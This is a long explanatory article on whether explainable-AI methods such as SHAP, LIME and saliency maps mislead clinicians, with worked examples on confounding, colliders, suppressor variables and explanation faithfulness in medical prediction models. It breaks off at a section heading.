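# Can explainable AI mislead clinicians? Correlation, causation and false security

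## Medical prediction models, their explanations and the argument against them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for showing how an AI model arrived at its output. Medicine is one of the fields where demand for it is strongest. AI systems now help doctors diagnose disease, estimate risk and plan operations, and doctors who must act on an output, or patients who must live with the result, reasonably want to know where it came from. In recent years, a number of statisticians, physicians and philosophers have argued that XAI often meets this need poorly. They say clinicians mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the disease, and so trust a prediction more because its explanation looks right, or reject a good model because its explanation looks wrong. Other researchers think medicine needs explanations, or is at least better off with them.

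### What a prediction model does

A medical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition (diagnosis) or will develop one (prognosis). For example, a cardiologist using SCORE-2, a European model, enters a patient's age, smoking status, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol values, and receives an estimate of the patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years.

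Developers build such a model from the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. They usually adjust the model, as *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) describes, so that its estimates match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. They do not need to know what causes the disease. If patients on a certain drug have the disease more often, the prescription is a useful input, whether or not the drug contributes to the disease.

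Statisticians judge a prediction model's accuracy mainly by its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the model's ability to estimate higher risks for patients who have the condition than for those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% will have the condition.

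A model can easily have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every estimate from a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave its discrimination unchanged, because the order of the patients would stay the same. A model that gave every patient the average risk of the population would be well calibrated but have no ability to discriminate between patients. Which property matters more depends on the use. Ward staff deciding whom to see first need a good ranking, while a doctor who prescribes a drug only above a 10% risk needs a predicted risk of 10% to match the actual risk.

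A model can have both properties and still fail to help in practice. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain*, discuss an AI system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers there recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests. In a retrospective study, the system alone recognised a larger share and did so sooner, in some cases by minutes. Researchers then ran a randomized trial and found no significant difference between dispatchers who received the alerts and those who did not. Although the dispatchers knew how well the system had performed, they rarely acted adequately on its alerts.

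Amann and colleagues suggest a lack of trust as one possible cause. The system raised many false alarms and did not show which part of the conversation had triggered an alert or how certain the detection was, so dispatchers had little basis for deciding whether to believe it. Cases like this make explanations attractive, though it is less clear how much one would have helped here. Cardiac arrests make up fewer than 1% of the calls, and even a good detector will produce many false alarms for a condition that rare.

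### Why many models are black boxes

A clinician can work through a short scoring rule by hand, but a black box is a model too complex for its users, and often its makers, to follow from input to output. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the large number of parameters (numerical settings adjusted during training), the complicated ways they combine, and nonlinear transformations, in which equal changes in an input do not produce equal changes in the output. A diagnostic system may contain millions of parameters, and a doctor who inspected them would learn nothing useful about why the system called one skin lesion malignant and another benign.

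Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, call this inference opacity. They distinguish it from training opacity, which means that experts cannot say how the training data led to these particular parameters. Learning algorithms are so sensitive that changing the order of the training examples can lead to a different final model.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that an engineer could in principle completely describe the inner workings of even the most complex program. The description would be too long and complicated for a human to understand. A company may also keep its model secret, but that is a separate problem.

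Developers accept this because complex models tend to do better with very large numbers of inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the letters of a genetic sequence. Babic and colleagues note that complex models often have no particular advantage when they use a few well-chosen entries from a patient's record. The type of algorithm also does not determine whether a model is a black box. Carriero and colleagues observe that a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, becomes hard to follow once it has hundreds of inputs, and that developers can constrain a neural network until people understand it easily. A statistician can also understand some models that a nurse cannot.

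### Kinds of explanation

One response to the problem is to avoid black boxes and use inherently interpretable models, such as a short decision tree or a scoring rule that adds a few points for each risk factor. These models are simple enough for users to follow directly, so the model serves as its own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build such models for decisions with serious consequences, and that trying to explain black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

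The other response is to keep the black box and use a separate method after training to explain its predictions (post hoc explanation). Typically a second, simpler algorithm approximates the black box's outputs. Babic and colleagues stress that developers fit this second algorithm to the black box's predictions, not to the original patient data, and that the black box still makes the predictions. Explanations can cover a model's behaviour as a whole (global explanations) or a single patient's result (local explanations). Local explanations matter most at the bedside and come in several forms.

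A feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. LIME, one of the best-known methods, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. SHAP, the main alternative, calculates the shares using a rule from game theory.

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the regions that most influenced the model's output. On a chest X-ray, it might colour an area of the right lung red. One common method, Grad-CAM, weights the visual features that the network detected in each region by how strongly the output responds to them. The map shows where the influential pixels are but not what about them mattered, so if a patch of lung is red, the network may have responded to a tumour, a scar or the edge of a medical device.

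A written rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, usually generated by a language model. For example, a system might return a diagnosis of pneumonia with two lines about the patient's fever and a shadow on the scan. This form of explanation is the closest to what a colleague would offer. But the language model generates those lines the same way it generates any other text, and they may not match the computation behind the diagnosis.

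### A worked Shapley calculation

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the members, and the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction as the winnings.

Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B. The predicted risk is 10%, the average, when neither is known, 16% when only A is known, 20% when only B is known, and 34% when both are known. Together the inputs raise the predicted risk by 24 percentage points, which the method has to divide between them. But A's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after B. Shapley's solution is to average each input's contribution over every possible order.

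| Order in which the inputs enter | Points that A adds | Points that B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 16 − 10 = 6 | 34 − 16 = 18 |
| B, then A | 34 − 20 = 14 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 10 | 14 |

So A receives 10 points and B receives 14, and these sum to the 24-point difference. They always will, for any model and any number of inputs, which is a large part of the method's appeal. For a model with *n* inputs the general rule is

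$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\right]$$

where $\phi_i$ is the share of input $i$, $S$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the predicted risk when only the inputs in $S$ are known. Ten inputs already have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the software approximates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model, as the TreeSHAP program does for models built from decision trees.

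The shares also leave out how A and B interact. Alone, A adds 6 points and B adds 10. The remaining 8 points arise only when both are present, and the rule assigns 4 to each. A doctor who sees "A: 10, B: 14" cannot tell that the combination mattered. A model in which A always added 10 points and B always added 14 would produce the same explanation for this patient. But with only A known, that model would give a risk of 20%, while the model in the example gives 16%.

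Treating an input as "not known" also requires choosing a reference group. Most models need a value for every input, so the software fills the gaps with values from this group and averages the results. In their own simulation, Carriero and colleagues used 5,000 individuals drawn at random from their development data as the reference group. SHAP values therefore describe how a patient's prediction differs from the average for that group, and a different group could change each input's share of the difference. The calculation uses only the model's outputs and has no term for what would happen to the patient if a treatment changed A.

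### How the debate developed

Rudin wanted to do away with black boxes, but the philosopher Alex John London defended them in 2019. According to Blackman and Veerapen, London valued accuracy above explainability and argued that medicine already does the same, since doctors routinely rely on treatments whose mechanism is uncertain. Blackman and Veerapen contrast him with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed explainability as a fifth principle of biomedical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. They believe the two philosophers have been cited so often that the literature has split into a camp for each.

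Two critiques of post hoc explanation followed in 2021. In July, Babic and colleagues warned in *Science* that it produces "ersatz understanding". In November, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, advised against requiring explainability for clinical use and called for rigorous validation instead. Amann and colleagues took a middle position in February 2022, arguing that the value of an explanation depends on the system, its users and its role in the decision, so each system needs its own assessment.

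Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 publications that argued for or against the need for explainability in clinical AI. The publications appeared in 25 journals over six years, and a running tally of their positions showed neither a consensus nor a trend.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare*, published online in October 2025 and in the January 2026 volume of the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, is the fullest short statement of the critics' thesis in recent work. It covers complex prediction models in general, including those built without AI techniques. The paper argues that XAI may not provide insights relevant to medical decisions and can lead to misplaced trust, mainly because readers find it hard not to interpret explanations causally.

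The paper concludes from this that explanations can cause two opposite errors. One is confirmation bias, in which an explanation that agrees with what a doctor already believes strengthens the belief, whatever the quality of the prediction. The other is false dismissal, in which a doctor rejects an accurate model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. Earlier critics had concentrated on excessive trust. If both errors occur, telling clinicians to be more sceptical will not help much, because more scepticism toward odd-looking explanations means more false dismissals. The paper proposes basing trust on validation and impact studies instead of explanations. Impact studies test whether using a model improves decisions or patients' health, and the outcome of interest in this paper is shared decision-making between doctor and patient. The paper argues only that explanations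 can have these effects on their readers, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

More replies appeared in 2026. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations only approximate what a black box computes, but argue that they can still be useful, for instance by helping a doctor predict how the output would change with the input. They add that human experts' explanations also often fail to match the process behind their judgments, yet doctors rely on them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues for requiring AI to be explainable. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) is closer to the critics' position, claiming that people can trust a model nobody can explain if good reasons justify its use.

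### The argument in six premises

Assembled from these papers, the case against relying on explanations runs as follows.

1. An explanation of a prediction reports associations that the model found in its training data, and these need not be causes of the disease.
2. A post hoc explanation may not report even the model's own computation. In the usual term, it may lack faithfulness.
3. Clinicians judge an explanation largely by its plausibility, that is, by how well it fits what they already believe.
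4. Plausibility is a poor sign that a prediction is accurate.
5. Explanations therefore produce unwarranted trust in some predictions and unwarranted rejection of others.
6. Testing should therefore carry the weight that people now place on explanations.

The critics use "false security" to mean the unwarranted trust in premise 5, where an explanation raises confidence in a prediction without making the prediction more likely to be right. Evans (2026) likewise warns that health professionals using clinical decision support software may trust an inaccurate prediction if the explanation seems satisfactory.

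The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. Premise 5 would not follow if clinicians did not judge explanations by plausibility, or if plausible explanations did go with accurate predictions, however little the explanations revealed about causes or computations. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to believe premise 4, because a model can predict well from associations that make no medical sense, and a post hoc method can give a plausible explanation that is quite different from what the model computed.

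Premise 2 applies only to post hoc explanations. Carriero and colleagues argue that premise 1 holds for fully transparent models as well, because a readable scoring rule also consists of associations. Rudin's proposal would therefore answer the objection about faithfulness but not the one about causes. The step to premise 6 also assumes that testing can find the failures that explanations miss. The Copenhagen trial shows that this testing has to include the people who use a model, since the retrospective study of the system alone did not reveal that dispatchers would disregard it.

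Defenders of interpretability reply that a test shows how often a model was right about the patients in the test, which cannot replace understanding when a decision depends on a biological mechanism. They argue that a doctor who chooses a drug for how it acts on a particular tumour needs to know whether the prediction is based on that action or on something that merely correlated with it in the data.

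## Why an explanation of a prediction is not an explanation of the disease

By the critics' first premise, a doctor cannot learn from the explanation whether a prediction depends on how a drug acts, because an input can be associated with a disease in several ways without causing it.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Part of the confusion comes from the word "explanation". Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that in XAI it usually means an account of how a model works. A scientist who explains a disease, however, gives an account of something in the world. Carriero and colleagues (*Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, December 2025) define the difference more precisely with a framework that the statistician Galit Shmueli published in 2010, which separates three purposes for building statistical models.

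A descriptive model summarises patterns in existing data. It might show which characteristics are more common in women with breast cancer than in those without it. Users of a predictive model, such as one that looks for a broken femur on an X-ray, care mainly about how good its estimates are for new patients. An explanatory model estimates an intervention effect, which is the change in an outcome that would follow from changing a treatment or exposure. For example, it might estimate how much a patient's risk of fatal cardiovascular disease would fall if the patient stopped smoking. Randomised experiments give the best evidence for such effects, because chance alone decides who receives the treatment. Without randomisation, researchers have to make and defend assumptions about what causes what.

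Carriero and colleagues classify XAI as description. A prediction model consists of associations from patient records, so an explanation of how it works also indirectly describes those records. Much like the descriptive study, a SHAP chart for a breast cancer model shows which characteristics were associated with cancer in these women. Those characteristics may also be causes of the disease, but nothing in the calculation ensures that they are.

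### A simulated kidney-disease model

Nobody knows all the causes of disease in real patients, so it is hard to tell how much associations differ from causes. Carriero and colleagues simulated patients instead. They chose the causes of kidney disease, generated data from them, and compared the explanation of a prediction model with those causes.

The simulated patients are in hospital with suspected kidney disease. The model's inputs are smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. Diabetes is a cause of kidney disease in the simulation but is not in the records. The researchers used XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small decision trees, to train the model on 20,000 simulated patients, then tested it on another 100,000. The model was good by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.80 and good calibration, but its SHAP values were a poor guide to the causes of the disease.

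| Input | Role in the simulation | Place in the SHAP explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease | Smallest contribution |
| Hypertension | Causes kidney disease | Much larger contribution than smoking |
| Age | Raises the risk of kidney disease | Older age lowers the predicted risk |
| Insulin prescription | No effect on kidney disease | Largest contribution |

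Smoking looks unimportant because, in this simulation, it harms the kidneys only through hypertension. Hypertension is an intermediate, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. Once the model has a patient's blood pressure status, smoking adds little or nothing to the prediction. A patient who concluded from the chart that smoking does not matter for the kidneys would be wrong.

Age looks protective because the data include only hospital patients. Old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital. Epidemiologists call hospital admission a collider here, meaning a variable with two or more causes in the system under study. Selecting people by a collider can create an association between its causes, or reverse one that already exists.

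| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents with kidney disease | 40 (4%) | 100 (10%) |
| In hospital, with kidney disease | 30 | 75 |
| In hospital, without kidney disease | 60 | 225 |
| Share of hospital patients with kidney disease | 30 of 90 (33%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |

Older residents have kidney disease two and a half times as often as younger ones. Among hospital patients the pattern reverses, because older people are there for many other reasons, while a younger patient is quite likely to have kidney disease. The data contain no error, so a model for use in that hospital should give younger patients the higher risk. A developer who reversed this to match the general population would make the model's predictions worse. The best-known real case of a risk factor pointing in a surprising direction is a pneumonia model that rated asthma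 as protective.

### Counting the insulin patients

Insulin tops the chart because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. Here the confounder is diabetes, which causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have diabetes, and half of those 200 take insulin. Kidney disease affects 30% of the diabetics and 5% of the other patients, and insulin has no effect on it.

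| Group | Patients | With kidney disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, takes insulin | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Diabetes, no insulin | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| No diabetes | 800 | 40 | 5% |

If the records list insulin but not diabetes, developers can only compare insulin users with everyone else. Kidney disease affects 30 of the 100 users (30%) and 70 of the other 900 patients (7.8%). A model that gives these two percentages as its risk estimates is perfectly calibrated. The average risk is 10%, so SHAP correctly reports that insulin raises a user's estimate by 20 percentage points.

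If all 100 users stop taking insulin, the model's estimate for each falls from 30% to 7.8%, but 30 of them still have kidney disease, so the intervention effect on kidney disease is zero. All 100 also have untreated diabetes. Carriero and colleagues use insulin as their example because acting on the explanation would be useless and would probably harm the patients.

Recording diabetes would solve the problem here. Among diabetics the risk is 30% with or without insulin, so a model with both inputs could ignore insulin. But a reader cannot tell from the original model's explanation that diabetes is missing, because an attribution divides the prediction only among the inputs that the model has.

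### The Table 2 fallacy

Replacing the black box with a simpler model would not help. The insulin model would fit on a card that reads "takes insulin, 30%; does not, 7.8%". That model is fully interpretable, but a nurse who took it as a reason to stop insulin would make the same mistake.

Epidemiologists knew about this problem before XAI became popular. Their papers often list the coefficients of a regression model in Table 2. In 2013 Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in such a table as a causal effect. Researchers usually choose the variables in a regression to isolate the effect of one exposure, and the same choice can be wrong for estimating the effects of the other variables.

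Suppose the researchers want to estimate the effect of hypertension on kidney disease. Smoking causes hypertension and might also damage the kidneys in other ways, so they include smoking in the regression to remove its influence. If they have also dealt with the other confounders, the coefficient for hypertension estimates that effect. But the coefficient for smoking compares smokers and non-smokers with the same blood pressure status, so it leaves out any damage smoking does by raising blood pressure. In the simulation, smoking damages the kidneys only by raising blood pressure. To estimate the full effect of smoking, the researchers would need another regression, without hypertension.

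Carriero and colleagues say that the assumptions for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable in a model. Designing a model to estimate the effect of a single treatment therefore does not make the contributions of its other inputs causal. Users of an inherently interpretable model can see exactly which associations it contains, but they still need outside medical knowledge to tell which are causal.

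### Inputs with no relation to the disease

An attribution can even assign importance to an input that has no association with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens with suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the outcome on its own, but improves a prediction by removing noise from another input.

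Their medical example is a hypothetical disease that raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, say from 120 at age 40 to 140 at age 70, so a reading of 140 is 20 points too high for a 40-year-old but normal for a 70-year-old. A good model has to use age to work out how far a reading is above normal. SHAP would show age lowering the older patient's predicted risk, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that older people get the disease less often.

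Haufe and colleagues also prove the point for a simple linear model. The first input is the sum of a signal from the disease and some noise. The second contains only noise, which has a correlation of $c$ with the noise in the first. In the best linear model, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the two inputs satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in each. If the correlation is 0.9 and the first input's noise is twice as large, the ratio is −1.8. The input that has nothing to do with the disease gets nearly twice the weight of the informative one, and with a larger noise ratio it would get more still.

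LIME, the usual versions of SHAP, and several methods that calculate how sensitive a network's output is to each input assign importance to suppressors. So do counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the inputs that would alter the result. A few methods assign no importance to suppressors in these examples. One of them, Pattern, applies only to linear models, and its extension to neural networks has done worse than other methods on non-linear data.

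The blood pressure model does use age, so an explanation of its calculation can fairly mention it. But Haufe and colleagues question what "using" an input means here. If the 40-year-old with a reading of 140 became 70, the normal level and the reading would both rise by 20, so the excess and the prediction would stay the same. The explanation attributes part of the prediction to age even though neither the disease nor the model's estimate varies with it.

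This matters for research as well as for bedside decisions. Carriero and colleagues list generating hypotheses among the legitimate uses of explanations. Haufe and colleagues are more sceptical, because a researcher who follows up a highly ranked input may be studying a suppressor. They believe suppressors are widespread in real data, but their examples are artificial and show only that the error can occur, not how often it does in clinical models. Testing whether an input is associated with the disease by itself takes one line of code and would detect the obvious cases.

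### Attempts to make attributions causal

Some researchers have tried to fix SHAP by bringing causes into the calculation. Their proposals concern how the software should fill in inputs it treats as "not known". It can draw values from the whole reference group, or only from patients who share the values already known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods give the same result only when the inputs are independent of one another, which is rare in medicine.

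In the insulin example, the explanation depends on which patients the software uses to calculate it. Suppose developers have now recorded diabetes, and the model predicts 30% for diabetics and 5% for others, whether or not they are prescribed insulin. To explain the prediction for an insulin user, the software first estimates the average prediction when only insulin use is known. If it draws diabetes status from all 1,000 patients, the average is 10%, the same as with no information, so insulin gets 0 points and diabetes gets 20. If it draws only from insulin users, all of whom have diabetes, the average is 30%. Either input alone then produces the full increase, so each gets 10 points.

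Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argued in 2020, on causal grounds, that the first option is correct. Anyone can change one number entered into a program and leave the others alone, even if the quantities in the patient's body always change together. So in the causal graph of the program (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect), every input has an arrow to the output and no input has an arrow to another. On this reading, SHAP answers the causal question of how the output would change if someone entered a different value. Answering it requires no medical assumptions, because anyone can check the graph by running the program.

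The explanation describes only the program. If diabetes is missing from the records, Janzing's version of SHAP correctly gives insulin all 20 points, because the number entered for insulin is what changes the output. Drawing from the whole group also has a technical drawback, since it pairs insulin prescriptions with patients who do not have diabetes. No such patients exist in the example, so the explanation partly depends on what the model happens to produce for impossible cases.

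In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to account for the causes of the outcome itself. Earlier causal methods, such as Causal Shapley values, needed experts to supply a causal graph, which Carriero and colleagues say is rarely available for a clinical prediction model with many inputs. Causal SHAP estimates the graph from the data in three steps.

1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent once others are taken into account, and then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can.
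2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each causal path from an input to the outcome.
3. The software fills in unknown inputs in line with the graph, gives more weight to inputs with stronger estimated effects, and rescales the shares so that they again sum to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average.

Ng and colleagues simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP correctly gave it zero. The evidence from real patients is much weaker. For data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, where nobody knows the true causal graph, the researchers added inputs to a model in the order of importance each method had assigned and measured how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP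 had the highest AUROC on both datasets, but it beat the next-best method by less than 0.001, and results varied by about 0.02 between runs. A method can also score well on this test by ranking good predictors first, even if, like insulin, they don't cause the disease.

A more basic limitation is that the PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden variables, which Ng and colleagues acknowledge and hope to address in later work. In the insulin example, diabetes is hidden. Nothing else in the records accounts for the association between insulin and kidney disease, so the algorithm keeps the link between them. The rescaling in step 3 makes the problem worse. The model's prediction for an insulin user is 20 points above average, so the shares must add up to 20. Insulin is the only input available, so the method has to give it all 20 points, even though the correct causal answer is zero.

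Recording diabetes helps, though perhaps not enough. If the data cover only diabetes, insulin and kidney disease, three graphs fit them equally well. Diabetes could cause the other two, insulin could cause diabetes and through it kidney disease, or kidney disease could cause diabetes and so lead to insulin. Any doctor would reject the last two, but the algorithm cannot rule them out from the records alone. In the coffee example, it could find the causal directions because smoking and stress were independent causes of both coffee drinking and cancer risk, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the data.

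The table compares the methods for an insulin user whose prediction is 30%, against an average of 10%. The last row shows the intervention effect.

| Calculation | Question it answers | Causal graph it assumes | Points for insulin, diabetes recorded | Points for insulin, diabetes not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, unknown values from the whole group (Janzing's reading) | How would the output change if someone entered a different value? | Every input acts on the output, and none acts on another | 0 | 20 |
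| SHAP, unknown values from matching patients | How does learning this value change the expected output? | None | 10 | 20 |
| Causal SHAP | How should the prediction be divided if stronger estimated causes count for more? | One estimated from the data, with no hidden variables | 0 if the graph is right | 20 |
| Intervention effect | How would the patient's risk change if insulin stopped? | The true one, including diabetes | 0 | 0 |

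Sarpong and Commey reach a similar view of attribution in general. Most methods report associations relative to a chosen reference group. Interpreting these associations causally requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and even more rarely satisfy.

### How clinicians read explanations

This would not matter much if clinicians read explanations only as statements about the model. Defenders of explainable AI can reply that clinicians are able to learn the difference. Medical students learn about confounding, and doctors routinely distinguish a risk marker, which helps to identify patients at risk, from a cause they can treat. Cardiologists, for example, do not think that grey hair causes heart attacks.

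Some of the medical literature supports this reply. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder disease, discusses a study in which SHAP ranked low potassium or sodium as an important input. Of the patients with the disease, 87.7% had low levels, compared with 48.1% of the others. The review deliberately uses the term "model-associated predictor" and not "risk factor", because the low levels could reflect how ill the patients already were, their treatment or the timing of the blood test. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis research that found explanations in 64 studies, gives a similar warning about vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. A high dose may predict death because doctors give more to sicker patients.

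Other guidance encourages the opposite habit. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* claims that interpretability can turn statistical predictions into "clinical insights". Its example is a model for intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which SHAP ranked sedative use among the most influential predictors. Doctors can stop a sedative, so a reader looking for clinical insight might well ask whether to do so, but the SHAP value has no bearing on that decision.

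Clinicians may be most tempted to read a model's explanation as a cause when the causal story is plausible. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a hypothetical system that flags a patient for sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician will infer that sepsis has lowered the blood pressure and treat the patient urgently. That inference could be correct, but the explanation would look the same if a drug or bleeding had lowered the blood pressure, because it shows only that low readings raise the model's estimate.

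Interviews suggest that clinicians want help with decisions more than an account of the model. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of research on health professionals' views, cites two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output and had no interest in the model itself. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven interviewees favoured explanations that fitted their own mental model. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth".

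Clinicians also appear to like causal explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study based on clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. Those in the patient role also reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. Counterfactual explanations are the form most easily mistaken for advice. For the insulin model, a correct one would be: "If you were not taking insulin, your estimated risk would be 7.8% instead of 30%." This is true of the model, but a patient who stopped taking insulin because of it could die.

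These findings make causal misreading likely, but they concern what people want from an explanation, and someone can want a causal explanation without mistaking SHAP for one. The argument that clinicians can learn the difference is also strongest for familiar inputs. A doctor who sees insulin at the top of a chart will immediately think of diabetes, correcting the causal reading with medical knowledge they already had. The doctor has much less knowledge to draw on with an unfamiliar blood marker or a model with hundreds of inputs, and these are the cases in which an explanation seems to offer something new. Carriero and colleagues could explain every odd result in their simulation only because they had specified the causes themselves.

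Training would still be worthwhile if it taught clinicians to match the explanation to the decision. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) propose roughly that a feature attribution may be enough to communicate a patient's risk, but that justifying an intervention calls for a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. The insulin example suggests adding that the counterfactual has to be about the patient, not the model's output.

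Researchers could test the reply by showing clinicians the SHAP chart for the insulin model and asking how many of the 100 users would avoid kidney disease by stopping the drug. They could then repeat the question with "insulin" replaced by the name of an unknown protein. If training works, clinicians should answer both times that they cannot determine this from the chart.

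## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

The SHAP chart for the simulated kidney model misleads anyone who reads it as a list of causes, but it correctly shows that the model relies on insulin prescriptions. The critics' second premise is that clinicians cannot count on post hoc explanations to show even what a model relies on. A post hoc method may highlight inputs that had little to do with a prediction, or miss the ones that produced it.

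### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model computed its prediction. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which depends on the reader's beliefs, and from the prediction's accuracy, which depends on whether the patient has the condition.

CHAI describes a model that correctly classified two brain scans as showing a tumour. The explanation method ReX marked the tumour in one scan and an eyeball in the other. An eyeball does not cause a brain tumour, so the second explanation is implausible, but it may well be faithful. Models for brain imaging often rely on such features, which is why developers began to remove eyes and skulls from the scans before training.

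With a hypothetical model of this kind, it is easy to construct cases that have only one of the three properties.

| Property present | What the model relied on | What the map marks | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | The eyeball | The eyeball | "Tumour", but the patient has none |
| Plausibility only | The eyeball | A patch of brain that looks like a tumour | "Tumour", but the patient has none |
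| Accuracy only | The tumour | A corner of the skull | "Tumour", and the patient has one |

If a map marks a suspicious patch of brain that the model ignored, the doctor cannot tell from the map that anything is wrong, whereas a mark on the eyeball would at least make the problem visible.

### A second algorithm to explain the first

Babic, Gerke and colleagues base their objection on the second algorithm, which imitates the black box, often only for cases similar to one patient's. It cannot imitate the black box perfectly, because a perfect imitation would be the same function. Hatherley and colleagues quote a stronger version of this argument from Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary.

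The two-input model from the Shapley calculation shows what gets lost. Suppose A and B are findings that a patient either has or lacks, and an explanation method fits a formula that adds a fixed number of percentage points for each finding present. If all four combinations are weighted equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 8% and adds 10 points for A and 14 for B.

| Findings | Risk from the black box | Risk from the formula |
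|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 8% |
| A only | 16% | 18% |
| B only | 20% | 22% |
| Both | 34% | 32% |

The formula is wrong by 2 points for every patient. It also doesn't show that B adds 10 points in patients without A and 18 in patients with A. LIME gives more weight to cases that resemble the patient's own, which makes the errors smaller for those cases and larger for others.

Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because doctors wrongly believe they understand the model better. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that an explanation can confuse an investigation into a mistake. They make an exception for researchers who use several approximations to generate hypotheses and then test them.

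This argument proves that a simpler explanation leaves something out, but not that what it leaves out matters. An error of 2 points would be harmless in many decisions. Grad-CAM and SHAP also do not use a second model to imitate the black box. Experiments are needed to test whether their calculations identify what drove a prediction.

Rudin's proposal to use inherently interpretable models avoids the gap between explanation and model, and Babic and colleagues exempt such models from their main criticism. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares this approach with post hoc explanation and with trusting a model for its reliability alone, and considers it the most promising. Using an interpretable model doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning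 algorithms and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

Rudin accepts the critics' view of post hoc explanation, and her reply helps only where a readable model predicts well enough. Babic and colleagues warn that requiring such models everywhere would mean giving up deep learning. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a compromise for chest X-rays. The system divides the image into patches, scores each one independently and averages the scores, so a user can see exactly how much each patch contributed. But a neural network still produces each score, and the user cannot see why a particular patch scored high.

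### What a highlighted region leaves open

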